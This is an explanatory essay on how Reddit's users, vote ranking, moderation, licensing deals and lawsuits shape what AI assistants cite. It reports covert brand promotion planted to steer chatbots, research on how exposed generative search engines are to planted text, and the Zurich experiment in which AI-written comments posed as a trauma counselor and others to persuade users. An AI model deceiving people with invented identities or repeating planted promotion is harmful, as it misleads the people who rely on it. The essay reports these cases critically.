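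Another weakness is that the comments end in 2018. Waller and Anderson found that a community's politics can change quickly when new people arrive. Political activity on Reddit became much more polarized around the 2016 US presidential election, and newcomers accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. Individual members rarely became more polarized over time. A score from 2018 could therefore be wrong for a subreddit that has since doubled in size, even if none of its earlier members changed their minds.

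### Translated threads

Most of Reddit's daily users are now outside the United States. PPC Land reports that they made up 55% of the total from July to September 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, 53.2 million of the 130.3 million daily users were in the United States, leaving 59% elsewhere.

That shift in readership doesn't imply an equal shift in who writes. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Reddit said it offered machine translation in 30 languages and called it a major driver of growth outside the United States. A new reader in Brazil may therefore be reading a Portuguese version of a thread that Americans wrote in English. Communities in other languages, such as r/AskFrance, are growing too, but a translated archive can attract foreign readers much faster than a new community can produce threads.

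AI answers can send people to these translations. Peec AI, a firm that tracks citations for marketers, found in 2026 that 40–73% of Reddit citations in Google's AI products in non-English markets led to Reddit's machine-translated pages. This is a share of Reddit citations only, so if Reddit received 2% of all citations in such a market, its translated pages would receive about 0.8–1.5%. The figure also doesn't show the posters' nationalities. Many were probably American, given how much of Reddit's audience is, but a thread in English could also come from Canada, Britain or India.

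Translation can hide the origin of a value judgment more thoroughly than the origin of a fact. Suppose someone in Germany asks, in German, about lending money to a brother, and the answer draws on a translated thread. A warning about the US limit on tax-free gifts would be wrong for this reader, but the mention of dollars might reveal its origin. The view that adult siblings should each look after their own finances is harder to trace. In fluent German it looks like local advice, although the people who wrote and upvoted it may have had different expectations about family and what the state provides.

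Figures on Reddit's users are a poor guide to assistants that rely on local search in East Asia. The region has its own large question-and-answer sites, such as Zhihu in China, Naver's Knowledge iN in South Korea and Yahoo! Chiebukuro in Japan, each with its own members and habits. An assistant that draws on Zhihu may be as skewed as one that draws on Reddit, but there is no reason to expect the same skew.

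### When skewed membership skews values

When some groups write more than their share of posts, the balance of opinion on a question shifts only if the groups disagree about it. Suppose half of a population is under 40, and 60% of this younger half and 40% of the older half think that a brother must repay a loan whatever his circumstances. Opinion is then evenly split overall. In the invented forum where younger members wrote 82% of the posts, about 56% of posts would take that view, provided the authors are typical of their age groups and each post gives its author's opinion. Younger people's share of the posts is 32 percentage points higher than their share of the population, but the share of support for the view rises by only about six points.

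If 90% of the younger half and 10% of the older half held the view, the same forum would show about 75% in favor. If both halves agreed, the age skew would make no difference. Reddit's Democratic lean therefore matters more in an answer about gun laws than in one about whether to apologize to a friend. The scarcity of women on Stack Overflow probably matters little to an answer about how to sort a list, and more to one about how programmers should treat a colleague who makes mistakes.

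The condition that authors are typical of their groups often isn't met, because people post for a reason. The formula for shares of text also applies to groups defined by experience. Suppose that 20% of people who lent money to a relative never got it back, and that this share is the same for men and women, young and old. If the people who weren't repaid post about it four times as often as the others, they write half of the posts (0.2 × 4 = 0.8, against 0.8 × 1 for everyone else). The authors could match the population perfectly in age, sex, education and party, and a reader would still conclude that family loans fail half the time.

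Factual answers can also suffer when a group is missing from a forum, though the problem is then a lack of experience rather than a difference in values. Only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over use Reddit. A thread about recovering from a hip replacement may contain accurate reports from patients in their forties and almost nothing from people in their eighties, who may heal more slowly and live alone. Medical studies can fill that gap. But no study can settle whether an aging parent should move in with a daughter, and the threads an assistant finds may barely include the parents' side.

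## How votes, moderators and hidden promotion shape what stands out

Forum members write far more than most readers see. Reddit members wrote over 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and moderators and Reddit's staff removed more than 150 million of them, about 7%, according to the company's transparency report. Votes then lift some of the remaining comments to the top of a thread and leave others far down. Both the removals and the voting can happen before an assistant retrieves the thread. Voting and moderation keep out a lot of spam and bad advice, but they also favor comments that came early, agree with the majority or suit the moderators. They are much less effective against companies or programs that pose as ordinary members.

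### How Reddit ranks comments

The simplest way to rank comments is by score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. Suppose one comment in a thread about lending money to a brother has 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, and another has 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Their scores are 9 and 20, so the second ranks higher, although a third of its voters downvoted it. It may be ahead only because it is older and more people have seen it.

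In 2009 Reddit introduced an order called "best" to deal with this problem. It treats the votes so far as a sample, estimates what share of all readers would upvote the comment, and ranks comments by a cautious version of that estimate. The cautious version is the lower end of the Wilson interval, a range that statisticians use when they estimate a proportion from a sample:

Ranking value = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

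Here n is the number of votes, p is the share that are upvotes, and z sets the degree of caution. In *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, the programmer amix (2016) rewrote Reddit's published code for this calculation, with z at about 1.28.

For the comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, n is 11 and p is 0.909. The part in square brackets comes to 0.909 + 0.075 − 0.134 = 0.850. Dividing by 1.149 gives a ranking value of 0.74.

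| Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Share of upvotes | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.74 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.38 |

"Best" therefore ranks the comment with 10 upvotes above the one with 40. A comment with a single upvote ranks below both, because one vote is very little evidence.

The cartoonist Randall Munroe introduced the method with the same two comments in a guest post for Reddit, which Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009) quotes. He said the ranking would be wrong 5% of the time. The later code set z at 1.28, so the true share of upvotes should fall below the ranking value about 10% of the time, which allowed for more error than Munroe described. In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller uses a stricter z of 1.96, which lowers the two values to 0.62 and 0.54 but leaves the order unchanged.

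Outsiders can't tell whether Reddit still uses this formula. mitodl's *Sorting*, a page of developer notes, matches the "best" sort order to the calculation in Reddit's published code. But Reddit closed its code in 2017 and, according to Sherwood News' *reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works*, has since released almost no information about changes to karma, the running total of votes a member's posts and comments have earned.

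Even the published version only partly solved the problem of early comments. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argued that early comments still tended to stay on top. The formula can account for a comment having few votes, but not for the votes a late comment would have received if people had scrolled down to it.

Ranking by votes can also make a majority look much larger than it is. Suppose 70% of the voters in a subreddit think a brother must repay a loan, 30% would forgive it, and everyone upvotes the comments they agree with and downvotes the rest. With 100 votes each, comments for repayment get a ranking value of 0.64 and comments for forgiveness get 0.24. If there are ten comments for repayment, they take the first ten places, and the view held by 30% of voters doesn't appear in the part of the thread most people read.

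Real voting is less strict than this, and Reddit's etiquette guide asks members not to downvote a comment just because they disagree with it. But Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that ranking by popularity can overrepresent majority views and fill the top places with comments that repeat each other. Assistants may strengthen this effect, since Reddit Answers strongly favors comments that are already prominent.

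### Early votes attract more votes

A visible score can influence the people who vote next. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a news-discussion site and published the results as *Social Influence Bias* in *Science* in 2013. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote, or neither.

The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised the final score by 25% on average. The artificial downvote had no similar lasting effect. It drew some further downvotes, but also upvotes from members who apparently thought the comment deserved better.

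Chance alone determined which comments got the extra vote, so differences in quality can't explain the result. Herding was clear for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics or information technology. People often disagree about values in politics and in culture and society.

The site was not Reddit, where the effect may be larger or smaller. Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for a while, which should weaken herding. But an early upvote can move a comment up the thread, where more people will see it and vote. Either way, a score of 400 on a comment about family duty doesn't mean that 400 more people independently approved of it than disapproved.

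Even technical changes can affect which posts stand out. When users noticed different posts on Reddit's front pages, a spokesperson told Sherwood News that content was loading faster, which changed what people saw and when, and therefore what ranked higher.

### Site rules, community rules and unwritten norms

Reddit's sitewide rules forbid conduct including harassment, threats of violence and vote manipulation. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in late 2025 that communities add their own rules, and that people who don't find their perspective represented can start a community for it. This freedom helps readers of AI answers less than it helps people who browse Reddit, because a new community has few threads for an assistant to find.

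Subreddits also have unwritten norms. Eshwar Chandrasekharan, who later co-wrote the audit of Reddit Answers, studied them with colleagues in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018). They collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 of the largest subreddits over ten months in 2016 and 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a program to recognize the kinds of comments its moderators removed, then ran comments through all 100 programs. A comment that nearly all the programs would have removed probably broke a norm shared by most of Reddit, while one that only a few would have removed broke a local norm. The researchers read samples of the comments to identify each norm.

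Most subreddits removed racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography, and abuse and criticism of moderators. They also removed arguments about Donald Trump, although which side was unwelcome depended on the subreddit. Other norms applied to a group of similar subreddits or to just one.

Reddit therefore has some shared values, mostly about how members should treat each other, but much also varies between communities. The study covers a period around a bitter presidential election, so politics may have been more prominent than usual. Its method can also miss the reason for a removal. A program can learn to flag a certain word without showing whether moderators objected to the word or to the opinions of the people who tend to use it.

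A forum's rules can make a minority opinion look like the majority one. In r/changemyview, members post an opinion for others to argue against, and top-level comments must challenge some part of it. Most top-level comments under the post "Siblings should always repay loans" will therefore argue that siblings sometimes needn't, even if nearly every member thinks they should. An assistant that treated those comments as a sample of opinion would wrongly conclude that most members reject the post's claim.

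### One unpaid loan in two subreddits

Someone whose brother hasn't repaid a loan could post in r/legaladvice or in r/AmItheAsshole, where members judge who is at fault in a personal conflict.

Moderators in r/legaladvice remove comments that are anecdotal or don't address the legal question. In a thread about an unpaid loan, they may remove "My sister never paid me back either" but leave a comment about small-claims court. The remaining comments mostly take positions on factual questions, such as what counts as a contract or how long the lender has to sue.

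In r/AmItheAsshole, commenters judge whether the poster did wrong. After 18 hours, a bot labels the thread with the top-voted comment's verdict. That label is a value judgment, and it looks the same whether almost everyone agreed or the vote was close. The rules of the two subreddits would produce very different threads even if the same people wrote in both.

Stack Exchange limits opinion more directly. Its members earn reputation points, mostly when others upvote their questions and answers, and gain moderating powers as their points accumulate. On Stack Overflow, members with 3,000 points can vote to close a question, and nobody can add an answer once it is closed. A standard reason for closing a question has long been that it would mainly draw opinions. Elected moderators have further powers. Answers normally appear in order of score, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted.

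This system works well when the person who asked can test an answer, for example by running code, and report back. It is less useful for questions such as whether to tell a manager about a colleague's mistakes. Members may close such a question before people have given a range of views, so an assistant looking for advice will probably have to use another site. The points also give the most power to members whose earlier answers pleased other voters.

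### Political bias in removals

Moderators can also favor their own side. In *Politically Biased Moderation Drives Echo Chamber Formation* (2024), Huang, Choi and Wan studied more than 600 million Reddit comments. They estimated the political leanings of commenters and moderators, then compared these with removal records. Moderators were more likely to remove comments by people whose politics opposed their own.

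The study is observational, so other differences could account for part of the gap. For example, people who feel outnumbered may write more angrily, and moderators could be reacting to their tone. Still, the pattern is reason to doubt that the comments that remain in a thread are a fair sample of what people tried to say there.

Biased removals can have only a small direct effect on the balance of a thread. Suppose an invented thread has 60 comments on the moderators' side and 40 on the other. If moderators remove 5% of the comments they agree with and 15% of those they don't, 57 and 34 remain, and their side's share rises only from 60% to 63%. But people who keep losing comments may stop writing, and readers can't see what they would have said. Huang and colleagues argue that biased removals help create echo chambers, where members mostly meet views like their own. An assistant that retrieves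 threads from such a community will find agreement that exists partly because people who disagreed have left.

### What moderation protects

A forum without moderators would not give a neutral picture of opinion either. Spam would fill much of it, and the members with the most time and the most tolerance for abuse would write most of the rest. If moderators remove abuse, the people it targets are more likely to stay, which can widen the range of views.

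Some subreddits use strict rules to keep answers accurate. r/AskHistorians requires in-depth answers from people who know the subject, and its moderators remove jokes, guesses and family stories. A thread there may show one long answer even though hundreds of people tried to comment. An assistant explaining the causes of a war is better off using that answer than the removed comments.

Other rules protect people at risk. r/stopdrinking asks members to speak from their own experience instead of telling others what to do. r/SuicideWatch, where people in crisis seek support, forbids members to encourage suicide or to abuse others in the name of "tough love". These rules express values, and some people would prefer blunter advice, but the moderators have good reason to put the asker's safety ahead of a full range of opinions.

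Volunteer moderators rely on software to help enforce rules at this scale. Many subreddits use Automod, a program that usually searches for particular words or patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes a newer tool, Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a rule. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release later in 2026. Moderators can choose whether to use it and whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically.

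Such a tool might catch insults that avoid every forbidden word, but it could also misinterpret irony or dialect. In subreddits that choose automatic removal, a mistake could hide a comment before any moderator saw it. How one AI model applies the rules in these subreddits can therefore determine which comments another model can later retrieve.

Reddit also wants communities to rely less on karma and account age to decide who may post. Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reports that these requirements keep out many genuine newcomers as well as spammers. They can also block throwaway accounts, so relaxing them could bring in more posts about private problems, but Reddit's automated systems would then have to filter out more of the promoters.

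### A limit on moderators of large communities

A few moderators used to run many of Reddit's largest communities at once. In September 2025, Reddit announced a rule that nobody may moderate more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors each. Particle.news' *Reddit Retires r/Popular Default as Personalized Feeds Roll Out* gives March 31, 2026 as the starting date, and Reddit planned to phase the rule in over six months.

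In *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*, Huffman explained the change by saying that distinct communities require distinct leaders. According to Ars Technica's *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*, Reddit said that the change affected 0.1% of active moderators and would encourage "diverse perspectives and experiences", but moderators who spoke to Ars Technica disagreed.

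The rule matters even though it affects only a small percentage of moderators, because those moderators had a say in some of the most-read communities. But it limits only how many large communities one person can moderate. Moderators who share the same politics can still run a subreddit together, so the kind of bias Huang and colleagues found could continue.

### Covert promotion aimed at AI answers

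Some companies take part in Reddit openly. In October 2025, Axios named Sonos, GM and Spotify among those that had answered customers, corrected errors or tried to reach influential people there. It also reported that brands and news publications were creating accounts to feed AI chatbots. If an account carries the company's name, members can allow for the company's interest when they read its posts.

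Covert promotion hides the promoter's interest. *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, describes a new kind of spam in which brands post stealth marketing so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention them.

AI answers make hidden promotion on forums more valuable to the promoter. A fake recommendation in a quiet thread used to reach only the few people who opened it, but if an assistant retrieves the thread, the recommendation can reach anyone who asks a related question. Quiet threads also have fewer members to downvote or report a suspicious comment. And people who read only the answer won't see the posting history that might have exposed the promoter.

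Reddit's own figures give some idea of the scale of the problem. The company says its automated systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments and revoke close to two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Reddit also says users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous three.

Those 25,000 items are about 0.2% of Reddit's daily volume, since the 2.2 billion posts and comments from the second half of 2025 average about 12 million a day. The count includes only what Reddit detects, so it doesn't show how much gets through. A rise could mean more spam or better detection.

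Removing false votes may not undo their effect. If early false votes attract real ones on Reddit, as they did in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, some of the real votes will remain after Reddit removes the false ones.

Most of the known incentives for hidden promotion are commercial, so shopping questions are probably the most exposed. But commercial promotion can also carry value judgments. For example, a lender selling family loans could pose as a forum member who thinks relatives should always put loans in writing and charge interest. Campaigners have a reason to influence answers to moral and political questions directly.

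### The Zurich experiment in r/changemyview

In April 2025, the moderators of Reddit's r/changemyview announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there to study persuasion. The researchers posted 1,783 comments over about four months without asking members for consent, although the subreddit's rules did not allow undisclosed AI comments.

Some of the accounts claimed identities that gave their arguments extra weight, including a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second AI model first estimated traits such as age, sex and politics from the other user's posting history, so that the reply could appeal to that user.

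Members of r/changemyview award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, so the researchers used deltas to measure success. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. They also wrote that no member had voiced a suspicion that the AI comments were written by AI.

The comparison with human commenters is rough. Many people in r/changemyview reply quickly without trying hard to persuade, so the AI comments may have beaten a fairly low average. The deltas also don't measure how long anyone's opinion stayed changed.

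Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts. It condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong and banned the accounts involved. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish the results.

r/changemyview has detailed rules, active moderators and members who are used to testing arguments. Even there, invented people could win votes and deltas for months. Members can check an argument's logic, but they have few ways to check a claim such as "I'm a counselor and I've seen this many times". An assistant that quoted the comment would pass on professional experience that nobody had.

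### Content-injection barriers

Some websites are much easier to plant text on than others. Anyone can register on a forum or start a blog, but an outsider who wants a claim on a newspaper's site has to get it past an editor. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, call this difficulty the content-injection barrier and sort websites by it:

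- Low-barrier sites let users or owners publish freely. They include Reddit, X and personal blogs.
- Medium-barrier sites belong to news organizations and other companies with an editorial process.
- High-barrier sites belong to universities and governments.

The researchers count political parties' websites separately because they studied questions about party positions, for which a party's own site is the primary source. One question asked whether a party currently prioritizes limiting government debt or investing for growth.

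In September 2025, they put 280 questions about American and Japanese parties to OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search. They asked each question five times, which gave 4,200 answers. A follow-up by Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, collected 3,861 answers in May 2026, with different questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of all citations that led to low-barrier sites:

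| Model | US, 2025 | US, 2026 | Japan, 2025 | Japan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Under 8% | 0.1% or less | 7.2% | 0.1% or less |
| Gemini | 30.9% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 17.2% |

According to the introduction to the 2025 paper, low-barrier sites received about 30% of citations, but the results give that figure only for Gemini's answers to US questions. Claude relied more on medium-barrier sites, which received 59.3% of its citations for US questions in 2026.

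Both the questions and the Gemini model had changed, so the fall in Gemini's US figure is not good evidence of a trend. The differences between models within each year are more reliable, and they show that a forum post's chance of being cited in answer to the same political question can vary greatly between two assistants.

In 2026, the researchers also told the models that the user was conservative, progressive, or neutral and uninformed about politics. This barely changed the kinds of sites the models cited. The party the question was about mattered much more. When the question was about the Republicans, who were in power, the party's own pages received 0.9% of citations in Claude and Gemini and 10.3% in GPT-5. When it was about the opposition parties, their own pages received 21.3% in Claude, 19.8% in Gemini and 86.8% in GPT-5.

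Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to planted text than opposition parties. Party size may explain part of the difference, since three of the four US opposition parties were small and attract little press coverage. In the 2025 results, both the Republicans and the Democrats had relatively few citations to their own sites.

A citation to a low-barrier site also tends to support less of an answer. In Gemini's 2026 answers about Japanese parties, such sites received 17.2% of citations but accounted for 9.8% of the text by length. Planted text could still influence a voter who remembered only the sentence it supplied.

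Neither study involved planting text or looking for text that others had planted, so the percentages measure exposure to manipulation, not how often it happens. The "low-barrier" category is broad. It includes both r/AskHistorians and blogs with no moderator, although a false claim would probably survive much longer on such a blog. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its categories miss such differences.

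The results are also hard to apply to personal advice, where no website has the authority that a party's own site has on its policies.

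## Who decides which assistants can use forum text

Reddit sells some AI companies access to its forum text and tries to keep the others out, going to court if necessary. The AI companies then decide how much of the text their assistants retrieve and cite. The people who write and moderate the threads have almost no say in either decision.

### What a licensing deal buys

In a licensing deal, a forum company sells an AI company access to its users' posts. The access can be a bulk copy of old posts, which is enough to train a model, or a live feed that also includes new posts. The contract also specifies whether the AI company may train models on the text, display it in answers, or do both. If it allows both, the company can train a model on thousands of old threads about family loans, and its assistant can quote one of them to someone whose brother wants money.

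Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI cover both training and display. Reddit announced the Google deal in February 2024, the day it filed to go public. Google pays a reported $60 million a year for real-time access, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). OpenAI signed a deal in May 2024 for an estimated $70 million a year and also became one of Reddit's advertising partners. Neither contract is public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price is for training and how much for display, or whether either company promised to link to Reddit a certain number of times.

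Stack Overflow announced deals with the same two companies in the same two months but didn't publish the prices. OpenAI agreed to credit Stack Overflow when ChatGPT uses its posts. Stack Overflow has less to withhold than Reddit because its members publish under a Creative Commons license, which lets anyone reuse their answers if they credit the author and share adapted versions on the same terms. An AI company that pays Stack Overflow is therefore buying convenience and legal safety as much as the text.

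### What the deals earn

Reddit said in its IPO prospectus that the licensing contracts it signed in January 2024 were worth a total of $203 million over terms of two to three years. That total does not include its later deal with OpenAI.

Reddit now reports licensing income as part of "other revenue", which comes mainly from the AI deals, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here's What I Got Epically Wrong About Reddit* (2025). This revenue was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025 and, as Rijo reports, $48 million a year later, out of total revenue of $895 million. Licensing therefore brings in at most about 5% of Reddit's revenue, and nearly all the rest comes from advertising.

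At their reported prices, the Google and OpenAI deals would bring in about $32.5 million a quarter, or two-thirds of the $48 million. The rest must come from smaller licenses, other products, or payments above the reported prices.

Investors seem to expect much more from licensing than it earns today. Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new AI deals with its second-quarter results, even though sales had grown 61%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

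### Blocking crawlers

Reddit can charge for access only if companies can't easily take the posts for free. In mid-2024 it changed its robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website, to disallow most crawlers. Search engines lost access along with AI companies. Microsoft's Bing stopped showing new Reddit posts, while Google, which had a contract, still showed them. Reddit said the block was unrelated to the Google deal and that some search companies would not make promises about their use of posts for AI.

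A crawler can ignore robots.txt or collect copies of Reddit's pages from other sites. In August 2025, Reddit blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, from saving most Reddit pages. CJR reports that Reddit did this to keep AI firms from scraping the archived copies. The next month, Reddit backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that sites can use to tell AI developers what payment and attribution they require. By October 2025, no major AI company had committed to honoring it.

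### The lawsuits

In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, for allegedly scraping its site more than 100,000 times after saying it had stopped. Reddit made five claims under California law, including breach of contract, interference with its servers and unfair competition. It didn't sue for copyright infringement, probably because its members hold the copyright in their posts.

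Anthropic argued that Reddit's five scraping claims were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in March 2026. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports her reasoning that each claim involves something besides copying, such as breaking Reddit's terms of access or interfering with its privacy promises to users. The ruling matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defense against copyright claims but not contract claims.

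Thompson wrote in her order that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. But she was deciding only which court should hear the case, and she relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

Reddit filed another suit in New York in October 2025, over posts that reached an assistant through Google. One defendant, SerpApi, sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary people and sells the results. Its customers include Perplexity, another defendant, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity produced its contents within hours. Perplexity replied that it doesn't train models on Reddit's posts and only summarizes and cites them.

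The New York suit relies on a US law against bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. On July 31, 2026, a federal judge largely refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) confirms that the claims against both companies can go ahead.

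Google has had less success with the same law in its own suit against SerpApi. A California judge ruled in July 2026 that Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system had the authority of the copyright owners whose work appears in search results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. She dismissed the rest of the case on November 9. Reddit could face the same problem because it doesn't own its members' posts and its case concerns a barrier that belongs to Google. But the California ruling doesn't bind the New York court, which has decided only that most of Reddit's case can continue.

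### The dispute over Google's renewal

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed ending Google's right to train AI on its posts. The contract was nearing its end and the companies were negotiating a renewal, according to Quartz (2026). Reddit's leaders doubted that the deal was still worthwhile, since Google's AI answers lead fewer people to click through to other sites. The timing fits the prospectus, because a three-year contract signed in January 2024 would end around January 2027.

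Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, then made the complaint about AI Overviews public, calling Reddit "the antidote to an automated web" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results*, 2026). By the end of October, Reddit had apparently not announced that it would either renew or end its deal with Google. Its other revenue was still rising in the third quarter, so Google had presumably kept paying.

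A break with Reddit might change Google's answers less than expected, because the reported discussions were about training, while AI Overviews draw on Google's search index. To keep new threads out of those summaries, Reddit would have to leave the index or negotiate separate terms for it. Reddit has already lost visitors from search and is poorly placed to lose more.

Reddit's executives had also suggested a price that would rise as its posts became more vital to AI answers. That would give Reddit a reason to want more citations and Google a reason to cite other sites. Neither incentive depends on whether the posts fairly represent people's views.

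### The plan to make readers log in

Huffman announced on October 29, 2026, that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in" site. According to Oberoi's *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (2026), he wants the front page to stay open and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link to see the page they came for. Slashdot's headline, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), therefore overstates the plan. Reddit will first run tests in some countries outside the United States and has set no date for a general change.

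Huffman expects the login rule to improve recommendations, participation and advertising, and to protect Reddit's data. He says the "vast majority" of unauthorized access happens through pages that people can read without logging in. Reddit plans to keep selling licenses, and a licensed company with a direct feed doesn't need those pages, so the rule would mostly affect companies without a license. But if Reddit keeps threads open to visitors from search engines, a crawler can pose as such a visitor, so the rule may make scraping more expensive without stopping it.

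Readers may also find it harder to check an answer. Someone who clicks a citation in ChatGPT would probably still see the thread, but might have to log in to look through a commenter's earlier posts.

### The open-web objection

Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticizes Reddit's suit against Perplexity and SerpApi. Masnick points out that Reddit has no copyright in its users' posts, that SerpApi was scraping Google rather than Reddit, and that no defendant was a party to Reddit's contract with Google. Masnick (2026) sees such cases as attempts to put a "toll booth" on parts of the open web. Although the cases target AI companies, other people lose access too.

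The restriction on the Internet Archive supports this objection, since historians and journalists use its copies. High prices also favor the largest AI companies. A university group that wanted to build an assistant with a better balance of views could not pay $60 million a year for Reddit's posts.

Reddit replies that the scrapers are running an industrial "data laundering" business and that licenses let it protect its members. If someone deletes a post about a hidden debt, for example, Reddit can require Google and OpenAI to delete it too, but a scraper may keep its copy for years. Huffman has said that the open internet shaped his life, but that he still thinks the login plan is right for the site and the business.

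The point about deletion is a good reason to control access, but not to charge for it, since Reddit could demand the same promise from a company that paid nothing. A separate argument for payment is that AI companies profit from text that others wrote and from a site that Reddit pays to run, though this doesn't mean Reddit should keep all the money.

### Whether deals lead to more citations

An assistant may cite a forum more once its developer has paid for access. CJR writes that such deals cause Reddit to surface more often in searches. But it also describes a change to Google's ranking that boosted forums and nearly tripled Reddit's readership, from 132 million in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024. That growth began about six months before Reddit announced the Google deal, so the deal can't explain all of it.

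Assistants with a license to use Reddit's posts don't always cite Reddit more than those without one. Perplexity had no license, yet in Profound's 2024–25 count, Reddit's share of citations was at least three times as high in Perplexity as in ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews. Reddit alleges that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told the company in May 2024 to stop scraping. Google pays for Reddit's posts, but its Gemini assistant hardly cited Reddit at all in Tinuiti's count for shopping questions.

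ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell sharply in September 2025 and again in August 2026, despite OpenAI's deal with Reddit. A contract can give OpenAI the right to use posts without requiring ChatGPT to cite them.

Deals may still affect how often assistants cite Reddit. Perplexity may cite Reddit often because of the way it searches, and without a license ChatGPT might have cited it even less. Measuring the effect would require comparing the change in Reddit's share of an assistant's citations before and after a deal with the change over the same period in assistants without one. Suppose the share rose from 1% to 3% in a licensed assistant and from 1% to 2.5% in an unlicensed one. The deal would then account for at most half a percentage point of the rise, provided the two would otherwise have changed alike. Profound's dataset doesn't allow this comparison for Google and OpenAI because it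 starts in August 2024, after both deals.

Paying for a license gives an assistant little advantage as long as unlicensed companies can still get the posts. If Reddit wins in court and its login rule works, only licensed assistants could use new threads.

### "Invisible source skew"

AI companies can change their sources without telling anyone. Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" to describe how routine product decisions gradually reshape what people learn, while almost nobody outside the companies can see or contest the change. They don't claim that anyone intends to mislead, and each decision may make good technical or commercial sense.

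The first example is the fall in ChatGPT's Reddit citations. The second is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI at Elon Musk's company xAI. It appears not to have updated a single article since April 24, 2026, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections are waiting for review. Yet AI systems had cited it an estimated 356,000 times.

The third concerns training data. In August 2026, Google won an auction for the bankrupt Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails, with a bid of $10 million, although the sale was not yet final. Companies that are still in business don't sell their emails, so models may learn how businesses work mainly from ones that failed. Klonick and DiResta add that neither bankruptcy courts nor licensing negotiations are meant to check whether the resulting data is representative. Reddit's deals fit that description, since the public arguments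 about them have been over money, traffic and control.

"Invisible" is only partly accurate for Reddit. Promptwatch reported the August fall four days after its steepest drop, so outsiders could see that something had changed. But ChatGPT's users got no notice, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why it happened.

"Skew" is harder to establish because measuring it requires a fair mix of sources for comparison, and nobody has defined one for a question about lending money to a brother. Reddit's users are not typical of the population, so citing them less could make an answer more or less representative, depending on what replaced them. Klonick and DiResta show that ChatGPT's citations changed, but they don't compare its answers before and after. ChatGPT may also have kept retrieving Reddit threads that it no longer cited.

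Klonick and DiResta accept that newspapers and libraries were never neutral, but say their readers could at least identify who was making the choices. That is true, though newspaper readers never saw the letters an editor rejected. A clearer difference is that one company can change the sources behind hundreds of millions of people's answers overnight, whereas newspapers in the same country make their choices separately.

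### What members and moderators can do

Reddit's members own their posts, but its user agreement gives the company a free and permanent license that it can pass on to others. Since 2024 the agreement has mentioned AI training. A member can't approve one AI company and refuse another, or allow quotation but not training. They can delete a post or stop posting, but neither changes a model already trained on their posts.

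Members get no share of the licensing income either, though an equal split would give most of them very little. Reddit's other revenue was about $166 million in the four quarters to September 2026. At 2.2 billion new posts and comments per half-year, that is less than four cents each. Someone who wrote 200 comments in a year would receive under $8.

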